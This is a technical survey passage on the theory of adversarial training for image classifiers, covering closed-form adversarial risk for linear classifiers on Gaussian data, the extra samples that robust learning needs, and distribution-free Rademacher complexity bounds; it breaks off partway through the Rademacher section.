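# Gaussian data, linear classifiers and distribution-free results in the theory of adversarial training

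## Adversarial risk, and why linear classifiers and Gaussian data make it computable

Adversarial training fits a machine learning model so that its answers stay correct when someone slightly alters the inputs. Ordinary training minimizes the model's average error over a set of examples, while adversarial training minimizes the average of the highest errors that can be caused by altering each example within a stated rule. The method addresses a weakness that became widely known around 2014, when researchers found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make an accurate neural network mislabel it with high confidence. Spam filters and malware detectors had shown the same weakness earlier.

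Much of the theory of adversarial training concerns one simple case, a classifier that separates two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points with a flat boundary. Researchers studying this case concluded that robust models need more training examples, lose some ordinary accuracy, and can sometimes get worse with extra data. Other theorems hold for data of any shape, and a few seem at first to contradict the Gaussian results. Both sets of results use the same few definitions.

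### Definitions

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels. It is therefore a point x in 784 dimensions, where each coordinate is a brightness between 0 and 1, and it comes with a label y. The perturbation set B(x) contains the inputs that an adversary may substitute for x. It usually consists of all points within distance ε of x in some norm, which is a measure of a vector's length. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single coordinate. With ε = 0.1 in this norm, the adversary may change the brightness of every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range, and a 7 still looks like a 7.

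For a classifier f and a fresh example (x, y), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define two error probabilities:

standard risk = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

adversarial risk = P[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x) ]

Adversarial risk, also called robust error, is at least as large as standard risk, because B(x) contains x itself. The definition also assumes that y remains the correct label everywhere in B(x). Suggala, Prasad and colleagues objected to this assumption in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2019), pointing to images in which a small perturbation had changed what a person would see. They proposed counting a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a human viewer, gives the same label before and after it. They left open whether common image datasets have this problem at the radii used in practice, and most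 of the theory has kept the simpler definition.

Adversarial training chooses the model parameters θ that minimize the average worst-case loss over n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of loss(θ, x′, yᵢ)

Theorists often study an idealized form of adversarial training called robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks the model in a class with the fewest robust errors on the sample. They ignore how long a computer would need to find that model.

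A classifier that withstands adversarial perturbations on its training data may not do so on new data. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, that correctly classified about 96% of adversarially perturbed training images but only 47% of perturbed test images. The robust generalization gap is the difference between adversarial risk on new data and its average on the training data, here about 49 percentage points. Schmidt and colleagues reported about 87% accuracy on unperturbed test images for a similar network, so the failure was mostly in robustness rather than ordinary accuracy. On MNIST they found only a small gap, with robust accuracy of about 90%. To study how much data would close such a gap, theorists use sample complexity, the number of training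 examples a method needs to reach a stated error with high probability.

### Why the general problem has no formula

In general, nobody can compute the inner maximum for a neural network. Yin and colleagues note that even with one hidden layer, the function being maximized is non-concave, so it may have many separate peaks. For example, |x₁| + … + |x_d| is a network with one hidden layer, since |t| = max(t, 0) + max(−t, 0). If x is close to the origin, every corner of the ℓ∞ cube around it is a local peak, and in 784 dimensions a cube has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. A method that climbs uphill from a random starting point stops at whichever peak it reaches.

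Practitioners usually approximate the worst-case loss with projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point of B(x), moves every coordinate a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the point back if it has left B(x), and repeats. Schmidt and colleagues trained with 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on MNIST. The loss this method finds is a lower bound on the true worst case. A robust accuracy of 47% measured this way is therefore optimistic, since a better attack could only reduce it.

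Adversarial risk is also hard to compute because the data distribution is unknown. The risk is the probability that an input lies in the region where an allowed perturbation can make the classifier wrong, so computing it requires integrating over that distribution. A theorem about adversarial training requires an expression for how the risk depends on the number of training examples, the dimension and ε. A test set only gives an estimate of the risk for one trained classifier.

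### Linearity removes the inner maximum

A linear classifier has a weight vector w and predicts the sign of the score ⟨w,x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. With labels y = ±1, the prediction is right when y⟨w,x⟩ is positive. Now add a perturbation δ:

y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w,x⟩ + y⟨w,δ⟩

The perturbation appears only in the last term, and x does not appear there at all. The adversary's whole task is to make y⟨w,δ⟩ as negative as possible with δ no longer than ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm the coordinates do not compete for budget, so the best choice is δⱼ = −yε·sign(wⱼ) in each of them. Coordinate j then takes ε|wⱼ| off the score, and together they take off ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under the ℓ₂ norm, ordinary length, the adversary does best to step straight against w, which costs ε‖w‖₂. In general the largest value of ⟨w,δ⟩ over all δ of length at most 1 is by definition the dual norm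 of w, written ‖w‖∗, and so

worst-case score = y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖∗

The classifier is robustly correct on (x, y) exactly when the worst-case score, y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖∗, is positive, so there is no need to search over perturbations. If the loss φ is nonincreasing in the score, the worst-case loss is φ(y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖∗). Adversarial training then becomes an ordinary minimization problem, which is convex whenever φ is. The derivation assumes nothing about the data, so it holds for a dataset of any size.

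In high dimension, the choice of norm greatly affects how far a perturbation can move the score. If all 784 weights have size 1/28, then ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 784/28 = 28. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius 0.1 can therefore move the score by up to 2.8, while an ℓ₂ perturbation of the same radius can move it by only 0.1.

For a linear classifier, the worst δ is the same for every example with the same label, whereas a neural network's worst perturbation generally changes from image to image.

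### Gaussian data remove the integral

To pass from a worst-case score to a risk, one needs the distribution of y⟨w,x⟩. The Gaussian mixture model supplies it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x follows a normal distribution around yμ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Write x = yμ + σz, where z is a vector of independent standard normal variables. Since y² = 1,

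y⟨w,x⟩ = ⟨w,μ⟩ + σy⟨w,z⟩

A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal. However many dimensions the data have, the score therefore follows a single bell curve with mean ⟨w,μ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. A robust error occurs when the score fails to exceed ε‖w‖∗, which gives

adversarial risk = Φ( (ε‖w‖∗ − ⟨w,μ⟩) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard risk. Multiplying w by a positive constant changes nothing, so only its direction counts.

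Suggala and colleagues prove this formula for ℓ∞ perturbations. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) extends it to classes of unequal size, correlated features and a classifier with a constant term. The risk is then a weighted sum of two Φ terms, one per class. Schmidt and colleagues had used only an upper bound, exp(−(⟨w,μ⟩ − ε‖w‖∗)²/(2σ²)) for w of length 1. This bound is enough for their theorem but can be far from the exact value.

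Suppose there are two features, with μ = (2, 0.2), σ = 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. The first feature separates the classes well and the second barely does. One classifier weights the features in proportion to μ, which is the best choice when there is no adversary. Another ignores the weak feature.

| Weights w | ⟨w,μ⟩ | ‖w‖₁ | ‖w‖₂ | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.2) | 4.04 | 2.2 | 2.01 | Φ(−2.01) ≈ 2.2% | Φ(−1.68) ≈ 4.6% |
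| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3% | Φ(−1.70) ≈ 4.5% |

The order reverses under attack because the weak feature carries a signal of 0.2 and the adversary can move it by 0.3, so any weight on it does net harm. The differences are small (2.22% against 2.28% without the attack, and 4.63% against 4.46% with it), but the closed form is precise enough to show them. The exponential bound gives about 24% for the second classifier, which is too loose to compare the two.

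Even a curved boundary cannot get below 4.46%. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) shows this with an argument that covers general norms and correlated features. The argument starts with an adversary limited to one fixed move, which shifts every example of class y by −yv, where v is the allowed perturbation closest to μ. The shifted data form two Gaussian clouds with means ±(μ − v), which are closer together than the original means. No classifier has an error below Φ(−‖μ − v‖₂/σ) on these data, and giving the adversary more freedom cannot lower the error. A linear classifier with weights μ − v attains this bound. In the example, v = (0.3, 0.2), so μ − v = (1.7, 0), which points in the same direction as (1, 0).

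For two Gaussian clouds of this kind, the best linear classifier does as well as any classifier, at least when the distribution is known. This result relies on the data being Gaussian. In a second model with binary features, Schmidt and colleagues found that a simple non-linear classifier does much better than any linear one.

Two Gaussian clouds are not a realistic model of photographs. The same researchers explain that they chose this model because a specific distribution lets them prove lower bounds that hold for every learning algorithm and determine how many examples robust learning needs. In their model, robust learning needs more examples than standard learning by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the dimension. They add that any richer problem that can reproduce the Gaussian one is at least as hard. This is a good reason to use the model for hardness results, but a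 much weaker one for positive results, because a proof that a procedure is safe on Gaussian data gives no assurance about other data.

### Robust optimization and regularization

Regularization means adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss, a common guard against fitting noise. The term ε‖w‖∗ already resembles such a penalty, and for linear models the connection is older than the adversarial training of deep networks. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact version for the support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimizes the hinge loss max(1 − y(⟨w,x⟩ + b), 0). They let an adversary move all the training points, with a single budget c for the total length of the moves. If no hyperplane separates the two classes in the sample, minimizing the worst-case total loss is the same problem as minimizing

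c‖w‖∗ + (sum of the ordinary hinge losses)

The proof makes no assumption about the probability distribution of the data. The hinge loss rises by at most one unit for each unit of score lost, so moves of total length c add at most c‖w‖∗. Since the classes are not separable, every candidate hyperplane leaves some point on the wrong side, where the loss rises at the full rate. An adversary who uses the entire budget c on that point adds exactly c‖w‖∗.

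Adversarial training of a linear model is equivalent to norm regularization only on some datasets. It gives each example its own perturbation budget of radius ε, which puts the penalty inside the loss. An example whose score exceeds 1 + ε‖w‖∗ has zero hinge loss both before and after the attack, so the penalty doesn't affect its loss. The total equals the ordinary hinge loss plus nε‖w‖∗ only when every training score is at most 1. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too conservative because they allow the worst case at every point simultaneously. Even with a shared budget, the penalized objective is in general only an upper bound on the worst-case loss when the data are separable.

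The same care applies to linear regression, where the model predicts a number. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that for any data the worst-case squared error on one example is (|y − ⟨w,x⟩| + ε‖w‖∗)². Averaging over the sample and expanding the square gives

mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖∗ × (mean absolute error) + ε²‖w‖∗²

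The two classical penalized methods are the lasso, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the mean squared error, and ridge regression, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₂². Neither has a counterpart to the middle term, a penalty that grows with the model's current error. Even so, ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso gave almost the same coefficients across a range of penalty strengths on records of 442 diabetes patients. Ribeiro and colleagues prove exact agreement only under extra conditions, including positive outputs, centred inputs and sufficiently small weights.

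When there are more weights than examples and the examples are linearly independent, adversarial training fits the sample perfectly at every radius up to a threshold computable from the data. Its solution has the smallest dual norm of any perfect fit. Ridge regression and the lasso approach such a fit only as their penalty shrinks to zero. The change at the threshold can be abrupt. With a single training example, x of length 1 and y = 1, ℓ₂ adversarial training reproduces y exactly at radius 0.99 and sets every weight to zero at radius 1.01.

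### Which assumptions a theorem drops

These equivalences describe what a training procedure computes on a given sample. They require a linear classifier but no assumption about the data distribution, whereas the closed-form risk requires both a linear classifier and Gaussian data. "Without assumptions" can therefore mean different things, so it helps to check separately what a theorem assumes about the data, the classifier and the perturbation set.

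| Result | Data | Classifier | Perturbation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-norm formula | any | linear | ball in any norm |
| Closed-form adversarial risk | two Gaussian classes | linear | ball in any norm |
| Lower bound on sample size (Schmidt and colleagues) | two Gaussian classes | any | ℓ∞ ball |
| Rademacher complexity bounds (Yin and colleagues) | any distribution | linear, with an extension to small networks | ℓ∞ ball |
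| Learnability from finite VC dimension | any distribution | any class of finite VC dimension | any |

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of losses can match random signs, and VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Results that use either measure limit how rich the class can be instead of requiring knowledge of the distribution. Every row of the table has a condition in at least one column.

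Even the distribution-free rows keep one assumption about the data, that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever it is. The adversary alters a test input only after it is drawn. Photographs from a new camera, next year's spam and a training set of neighbouring frames from one video all violate this assumption, even at ε = 0. A guarantee for fresh data, Gaussian or distribution-free, then no longer applies as it stands. The dual-norm formula and the equivalence of Xu and colleagues still hold, because they concern only the given examples.

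## The two-Gaussian model of 2018 and the extra samples robustness needs

In 2018, the network described above had the highest published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues took its large robust generalization gap as a clue to the cause of adversarial examples. A network that resists attacks on its training images is evidently flexible enough to be robust on them, and it fails only on images it has not seen, so the obstacle might be a shortage of data. Some theories of the time held instead that no classifier could avoid adversarial examples, but one of these applied equally to human vision, and people recognize the altered images easily. To investigate the possible data shortage, Schmidt and colleagues asked how the sample complexity of robust learning compares with that of standard learning.

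The general bounds then available were too loose to answer this. A common guarantee for linear classifiers depends on the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. For the two Gaussian clouds that Schmidt and colleagues considered, this guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with the dimension even without an adversary, when one example is enough. Such a loose bound would hide any gap between standard and robust learning, which was another reason to study one fully specified distribution.

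### One sample for accuracy, about √d for robustness

The distribution is the Gaussian mixture model of the previous section, with x = yμ + σz. The mean μ has length √d, as it does when every coordinate is +1 or −1, and the noise level σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). A single coordinate then gives almost no information about the class. With d = 10⁶ and σ = 20, for example, the two class means differ by 2 in each coordinate, while the noise has standard deviation 20. A classifier that uses all million coordinates can still identify the class almost perfectly.

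The learning rule is as simple as possible. Multiplying each training example by its label turns it into a noisy copy of μ, and the learner uses the average of these copies as its weight vector:

w = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

Schmidt and colleagues prove three theorems about this model, in which c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants that do not depend on the dimension:

- If σ ≤ c₁d^(1/4), a single sample gives a classifier with standard risk of at most 1%, with high probability.
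- Under a condition of the same form on σ, the sample mean has adversarial risk of at most 1% against ℓ∞ perturbations once n ≥ c₂ε²√d. This covers radii between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. For smaller radii one sample is enough.
- If σ = c₁d^(1/4) and n ≤ c₃ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected adversarial risk of at least ½(1 − 1/d), where the expectation includes a random draw of μ.

Standard learning therefore needs only one sample as the dimension d grows, while robust learning at a fixed ε needs a number that grows like √d, up to a logarithm. The lower bound holds for any model, including neural networks, even with unlimited computing time. Such a bound can't show an error above one half, because a classifier that always answers +1 needs no training and is right on every positive example whatever the adversary does, which gives it an adversarial risk of exactly one half.

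### A worked example in a million dimensions

In this example, d = 10⁶, every coordinate of μ is +1 or −1, σ = 20 and ε = 0.5. The sample mean is w = μ + (σ/√n)g, where g is a vector of independent standard normal variables. The closed form Φ((ε‖w‖₁ − ⟨w,μ⟩)/(σ‖w‖₂)) gives the risk at each sample size. The entries below are typical values, which vary little between training sets because d is so large.

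| Samples n | Signal ⟨w,μ⟩ | Adversary's effect ε‖w‖₁ | Noise σ‖w‖₂ | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 7,990,000 | 400,000 | 0.6% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,198,000 | 60,000 | negligible | 99.95% |
| 75 | 1,000,000 | 1,006,000 | 50,300 | negligible | 55% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 896,000 | 44,700 | negligible | 1% |

With one sample, each weight is ±1 plus noise of about 20. This noise does little harm on an unperturbed example, because the errors in a million weights largely cancel when the classifier adds them up. The adversary's effect depends instead on the sum of the absolute weights, where nothing cancels. The average absolute weight is about 16, so the adversary removes 0.5 × 16 = 8 units of score per coordinate, while the signal contributes only 1. After 100 samples, the noise in each weight has fallen to 2 and the average absolute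 weight to 1.79. The adversary now removes about 0.9 per coordinate, leaving about 0.1 of the signal.

The √d comes from the same comparison. While noise dominates the weights, their average absolute value is about 0.8σ/√n, and the adversary wins as long as ε times this exceeds 1, which means as long as n is below roughly 0.64ε²σ². If σ grows like d^(1/4), then ε²σ² grows like ε²√d. (The approximation puts the turning point of the example at 64 samples. The exact value is about 76.)

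A practically perfect robust classifier exists for this distribution, and it is linear. A classifier with μ as its weights would lose 500,000 of its 1,000,000 units of signal to the adversary, and the remaining 500,000 would still be 25 times the noise of 20,000. However, the learner does not have enough data to find such a classifier.

The example lies outside the range for which the positive theorem gives explicit constants (σ up to about 1 in this dimension, and ε up to 0.25), but the closed form still applies. The constants are also very loose. At σ = 1 and ε = 0.25 the theorem requires 4,000 samples, while the closed form shows that one sample already gives negligible adversarial risk. The theorems establish how the required number of samples grows with the dimension, but they are not a guide to actual sample sizes.

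### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

A lower bound for all algorithms cannot refer to one known μ, since an algorithm designed for that μ would need no data. Schmidt and colleagues therefore draw each coordinate of μ from a standard normal distribution and ask what a learner can know about μ after n samples. Gaussian data make this calculation exact. Given the training set, μ again follows a normal distribution, centred at

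m = (n/(σ² + n)) × (average of the yᵢxᵢ)

which is the sample mean shrunk towards zero. To anyone who has only the training data, a fresh example of class y is then a draw from a Gaussian centred at ym, with a spread slightly larger than σ.

Suppose no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value. The adversary can then replace x by x − ym, which centers both classes at the origin and gives them the same distribution. If a classifier labels a fraction p of these points +1, it is wrong on a fraction 1 − p of the positive examples and p of the negative ones. These average to one half for every p, so every classifier has an average error of one half under this attack.

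It remains to find how often m is this small. Before the training data arrive, each coordinate of m is normal with variance n/(σ² + n), which gives

expected adversarial risk ≥ ½ P[ √(n/(σ² + n)) × maxⱼ|vⱼ| ≤ ε ]

for d independent standard normal variables vⱼ. The largest of them stays below 2√(2 log d) with probability at least 1 − 1/d. The condition inside the brackets therefore almost always holds when n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d), and setting σ = c₁d^(1/4) gives the theorem.

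The perturbation −ym depends on the training set and the label, but not on the classifier or the individual example. One shift per class therefore works against every model trained on the same sample. Similarly, perturbations computed against one neural network often cause errors in another. The adversary does not need access to individual inputs, because moving the class means by the same amount has the same effect. The lower bound therefore also covers a small change in the distribution between training and use.

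The proof counts only the cases where the adversary merges the two classes completely. When a coordinate of m is larger than ε, the adversary can still shrink it by ε. If what remains of m is short compared with the noise, the classes overlap heavily and every classifier errs often. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) computes the exact minimum risk for each sample size in this model.

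In the example above, the difference is large if the coordinates of μ are standard normal instead of ±1. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on the risk is almost 50% for up to three samples and close to zero from five samples on. The exact minimum risk is about 46% at 10 samples, 5% at 30 and 0.4% at 40. Unlike the plain sample mean, the rule that attains this minimum sets to zero every weight whose signal the adversary could cancel. Because the expression of Bhagoji and colleagues is exact, it also closes the log d factor gap between the upper and lower bounds.

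### Binary features and thresholding

Adversarial training already worked well on MNIST in 2018, so the need for extra samples found in the Gaussian model evidently differs between datasets. Because most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white, Schmidt and colleagues built a second model, the Bernoulli model, whose features take only two values. One class has a pattern of d entries, each +1 or −1, and the other class has the opposite pattern. Each coordinate of an example agrees with its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ.

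Let d = 10⁶ and τ = 0.025, so that a coordinate agrees 52.5% of the time. A learner can again use a single sample, multiplied by its label, as its weights. On a fresh example the score has a mean of 4τ²d = 2,500 and a standard deviation of about 1,000, which gives a standard risk of 0.6%, the same as in the Gaussian example. All the weights are ±1, so ‖w‖₁ = 10⁶. An adversary with ε = 0.0025 can therefore reduce the mean score by 2,500, to zero, and one with ε = 0.025 can reduce it by 25,000.

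More data help a linear classifier only up to a certain perturbation radius. Even a classifier whose weights match the true pattern has a mean score of 2τd = 50,000, which an adversary with ε = 0.05 cancels. Beyond a radius of 3τ, every linear classifier has an adversarial risk of at least one sixth, however large the training set. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, below that radius, linear classifiers need on the order of ε²d/log d samples. Because ε can be no larger than about d^(−1/4) here, the requirement is about √d up to the logarithm, as in the Gaussian model.

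*Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Lala, Sheng and Bepler, 2018), lecture notes from an MIT course, gives a shorter intuition for the same number. A robust linear classifier has to get the signs of its weights right. Learning one sign is like telling a coin with bias τ from a fair coin, which takes about 1/τ² tosses. When τ is d^(−1/4), that is √d tosses, or 1,600 in the example.

A small non-linear step removes the need for extra samples. Applied before the one-sample linear classifier, it maps each coordinate to +1 if it is at least zero and to −1 otherwise. The original coordinates are exactly ±1, so a change of less than 1 cannot alter their sign, and thresholding restores the unperturbed example. In the numerical example, the adversarial risk with one training sample is then 0.6% at every radius below 1, whereas the linear classifier alone had already failed at a radius of 0.0025.

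Thresholding does not remove the need for extra samples with Gaussian data. Many coordinates lie close to zero, where a small perturbation changes their sign, and the lower bound rules out every other kind of preprocessing too. The two models are equally easy for standard learning, but their robust sample complexities differ by a factor of about √d. Whether robustness needs more data therefore depends on both the distribution and the class of models. In the Bernoulli model, it does if the classifier must be linear, but not if any classifier is allowed.

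### Experiments with smaller training sets

Schmidt and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real images. They trained convolutional networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Each larger subset contained the smaller ones, and all had balanced classes. For each training-set size and attack radius, they recorded the best test accuracy among networks trained at different radii and, for SVHN, with different capacities.

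On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took considerably more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. SVHN was large enough to show both accuracies levelling off, and standard accuracy did so with far fewer images. The CIFAR-10 results were harder to interpret, because no known method exceeded 50% robust accuracy even against a mild attack.

These curves agree with the theory but do not test it closely. The number of pixels is the same at every point of a curve, so the experiment cannot show growth with √d. A robust network may also need more images for another reason, for example because its decision boundary has to be more complicated. The curves also do not show whether enough data would eliminate the gap on CIFAR-10, a question that later work studied with much larger training sets.

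The thresholding experiment is a sharper test, because the Bernoulli model predicts where thresholding should help. For MNIST, the researchers replaced the network's first layer with two fixed channels, max(x − ε, 0) and max(x − (1 − ε), 0), so that a black pixel gives an output of zero under every allowed perturbation. With this layer, networks needed significantly fewer images to become robust. Even ordinary, non-adversarial training came close to the best published robustness at ε = 0.1. The original network could have learned these filters, so fixing them only restricted what it could compute. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the same change made no significant difference, as expected from the model. The results also suggest caution in using MNIST to test defences, since a method may succeed there merely because it amounts to thresholding.

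### Rates for general Gaussian mixtures

The 2018 theorems assume noise of equal size in every coordinate, class means about √d from the origin, a low noise level, ℓ∞ perturbations and, for the lower bound, a randomly drawn mean. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar removed all of these assumptions. They allow any covariance matrix Σ and any perturbation set that is convex and symmetric around the input. The mean is fixed, and the learner knows neither the mean nor Σ.

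Their analysis depends on the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r, which is the distance between the two class means after the adversary has pushed them together. Distance is measured relative to the noise, so a vector a has length √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a). If v is again the allowed perturbation closest to μ, then r is twice the length of μ − v. The lowest possible adversarial risk is Φ(−r/2). Without an adversary, v is zero and r is the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio.

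Two distributions can have the same ordinary ratio but very different adversarial ratios. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, μ has length 6, and the ℓ∞ radius is 6/√d. If every coordinate of μ equals 6/√d, the adversary can cancel all of them, and no classifier does better than guessing. If instead μ has a single non-zero coordinate, equal to 6, the adversary barely affects it when d is large, and the best adversarial risk is about one in a billion.

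Dan and colleagues study the excess risk, the amount by which the adversarial risk of a learned classifier exceeds the lowest possible value. They then find the minimax rate, the best excess risk that any method can guarantee against the hardest mixture with a given r. It is approximately

e^(−r²/8) × d/n

where the upper and lower bounds differ only by factors that matter little beside the exponential. The method that attains this rate estimates the mean and covariance from the sample, finds the perturbation closest to the estimated mean, subtracts it, and computes the usual linear classifier for what remains.

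The sample mean does not have this guarantee. With unlimited data it converges to the classifier that is best without an adversary, which is usually not the most robust one. Dan and colleagues simulated a case with 50 features, a radius of 0.1 and a mean whose coordinates are all 0.1 except the first. The excess risk of the sample mean levelled off above zero. When the first coordinate is 1.1, for example, the sample mean's adversarial risk tends to 19.9%, and the best possible is 15.9%. Schmidt and colleagues could ignore this because their noise level was so low that both classifiers were nearly perfect.

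For the lower bound, Dan and colleagues use the fixed shift v again. They show that the excess risk in the robust problem is at least as large as in the standard problem with means ±(μ − v). Every standard problem arises in this way from some robust problem with the same signal-to-noise ratio, so known lower bounds for standard Gaussian classification also apply to the robust problem. Robust and standard learning therefore have essentially the same rate when their signal-to-noise ratios are equal, and robustness raises the sample requirement by lowering that ratio.

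For ℓ₂ perturbations and unit noise, if ε is less than the length of μ, the adversary shortens μ by ε, and the excess risk at a given sample size grows by a factor of about exp(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2). With ‖μ‖₂ = 5, this factor is about 2.7 for a radius of 0.2 and about 90 for a radius of 1. It stays bounded in every dimension if ε is at most a constant divided by ‖μ‖₂, but it can grow exponentially with the dimension when both the mean and the radius are large. The factor of √d from 2018 is therefore specific to one combination of mean, noise and radius, and other Gaussian mixtures give much smaller or larger factors.

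The general rates do not fully replace the theorems of 2018, which concern a different problem. Schmidt and colleagues asked when robust learning becomes possible in a dimension far larger than the sample, while the minimax rate describes how quickly the remaining error disappears when data are plentiful. The method of Dan and colleagues inverts the sample covariance matrix, which is impossible with fewer samples than dimensions. In the example above, it would need more than a million samples, whereas the sample mean was already robust with 100.

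### Noise, prior knowledge and the distribution-free question

Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why their lower bound might not apply to real images. One is that the noise may be much lower than the model assumes. In the worked example, reducing σ from 20 to 1 makes one sample enough for negligible adversarial risk at the same radius of 0.5.

The other way is to use prior knowledge. The lower bound concerns algorithms that work for most values of μ, and an algorithm may do well on the values that occur in practice while failing on the others. If all the coordinates of μ were known to be equal, for instance, an algorithm could average the million coordinates of a single example, which would reduce the noise from 20 to 0.02 and reveal μ almost exactly. Convolutional layers build in some knowledge about images, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building in more could reduce the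 number of examples robust learning needs. The extra examples may not need labels either. Dan and colleagues cite three papers from 2019 which show that unlabelled data can take the place of the extra labelled examples.

Schmidt and colleagues also left open whether the gap can exceed √d while a robust classifier still exists, and what happens for other perturbation sets, such as small rotations of an image. Their last open question concerns the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework of learning theory, which fixes a class of classifiers and allows every distribution, rather than fixing the distribution and allowing every classifier. Learning a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, takes a number of samples proportional to d in that framework, and they asked whether the same number suffices against an adversary.

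*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) reports that Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal found in 2018 that the robust and standard sample complexity bounds match for linear classifiers. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved that robustness increases the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor for any class of finite VC dimension. This is compatible with the Gaussian gap because a distribution-free guarantee must cover the hardest distributions, for which standard learning already needs far more than one sample.

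## Rademacher complexity bounds for linear classifiers under any distribution

Like VC dimension, Rademacher complexity gives guarantees that hold for every data distribution. Yin and colleagues used it in 2018 to bound the robust generalization gap of linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attack.

### Fitting random signs

To compute the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions H, take a sample z₁, …, zₙ and toss a fair coin for each point, so that σᵢ is +1 or −1. Then find the function h in H whose values agree best with the signs, and average the agreement over all possible tosses:

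R_S(H) = (1/n) E_σ [ max over h in H of Σᵢ σᵢh(zᵢ) ]

On a sample of two points, a class with a single function has complexity 0, because its agreement with the random signs averages to 0. If the class consists of the two constant functions +1 and −1, the best agreement is 1 when the two signs are equal and 0 when they differ, so the complexity is ½. A class that can produce all four labellings can always match the signs exactly, so its complexity is 1. With more points, the complexity of the two constants falls like 0.8/√n, to about 0.025 at n = 1000, while a class that can produce every labelling stays at 1.

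Symmetrization links Rademacher complexity to generalization. It is one of the three steps of the proof in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). The argument compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples reverses the sign of their difference in loss without changing any probabilities. The random signs represent these swaps. If no function in the class has losses that correlate strongly with the signs, none can have a much lower loss on the training sample than on fresh data.

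For losses between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every classifier in the class simultaneously, whatever the distribution:

expected worst-case loss ≤ average worst-case loss on the sample + 2R_S(worst-case losses) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

The last term of the bound is about 0.13 for n = 1000 and δ = 0.05. The bound needs no new proof when there is an adversary, because the worst-case loss is also a function of (x, y) with values between 0 and 1. The Rademacher complexity of these worst-case losses is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity.

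One can turn this into a bound on adversarial risk with the ramp loss, which is 1 for scores up to zero and falls linearly to 0 at a chosen margin γ. This loss is never smaller than the 0–1 error. Its slope is at most 1/γ in magnitude, so a standard inequality bounds the complexity of the losses by 1/γ times the complexity of the worst-case scores. For linear classifiers, the dual-norm formula gives those scores exactly.

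### The bound for linear classifiers

Let the class contain all weight vectors with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, and define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Without an adversary, the largest value of ⟨w,u⟩ over the class is W‖u‖_q, so the standard complexity is

R_S(F) = (W/n) E_σ ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖_q

An ℓ∞ adversary takes ε‖w‖₁ off every score. For each set of coin tosses, the expression to maximize becomes

⟨w,u⟩ − εv‖w‖₁, where u = Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = Σᵢ σᵢ

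Maximizing the two parts separately gives an upper bound. The first part is again the standard complexity, because multiplying a uniformly random sign by a label doesn't change its distribution. The second part is positive only when v is negative, and it is then largest when w has the largest possible ℓ1 norm. A vector of equal weights achieves this, with ‖w‖₁ = W·d^(1/q). Since the average of |v| is at most √n, the adversary adds at most εW·d^(1/q)/√n to the complexity.

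Yin and colleagues prove this upper bound together with a lower bound. Writing R̃ for the complexity of the worst-case scores, and c for a constant between 0 and 1, their theorem is

max{ R_S(F), cεW·d^(1/q)/√n } ≤ R̃ ≤ R_S(F) + εW·d^(1/q)/√n

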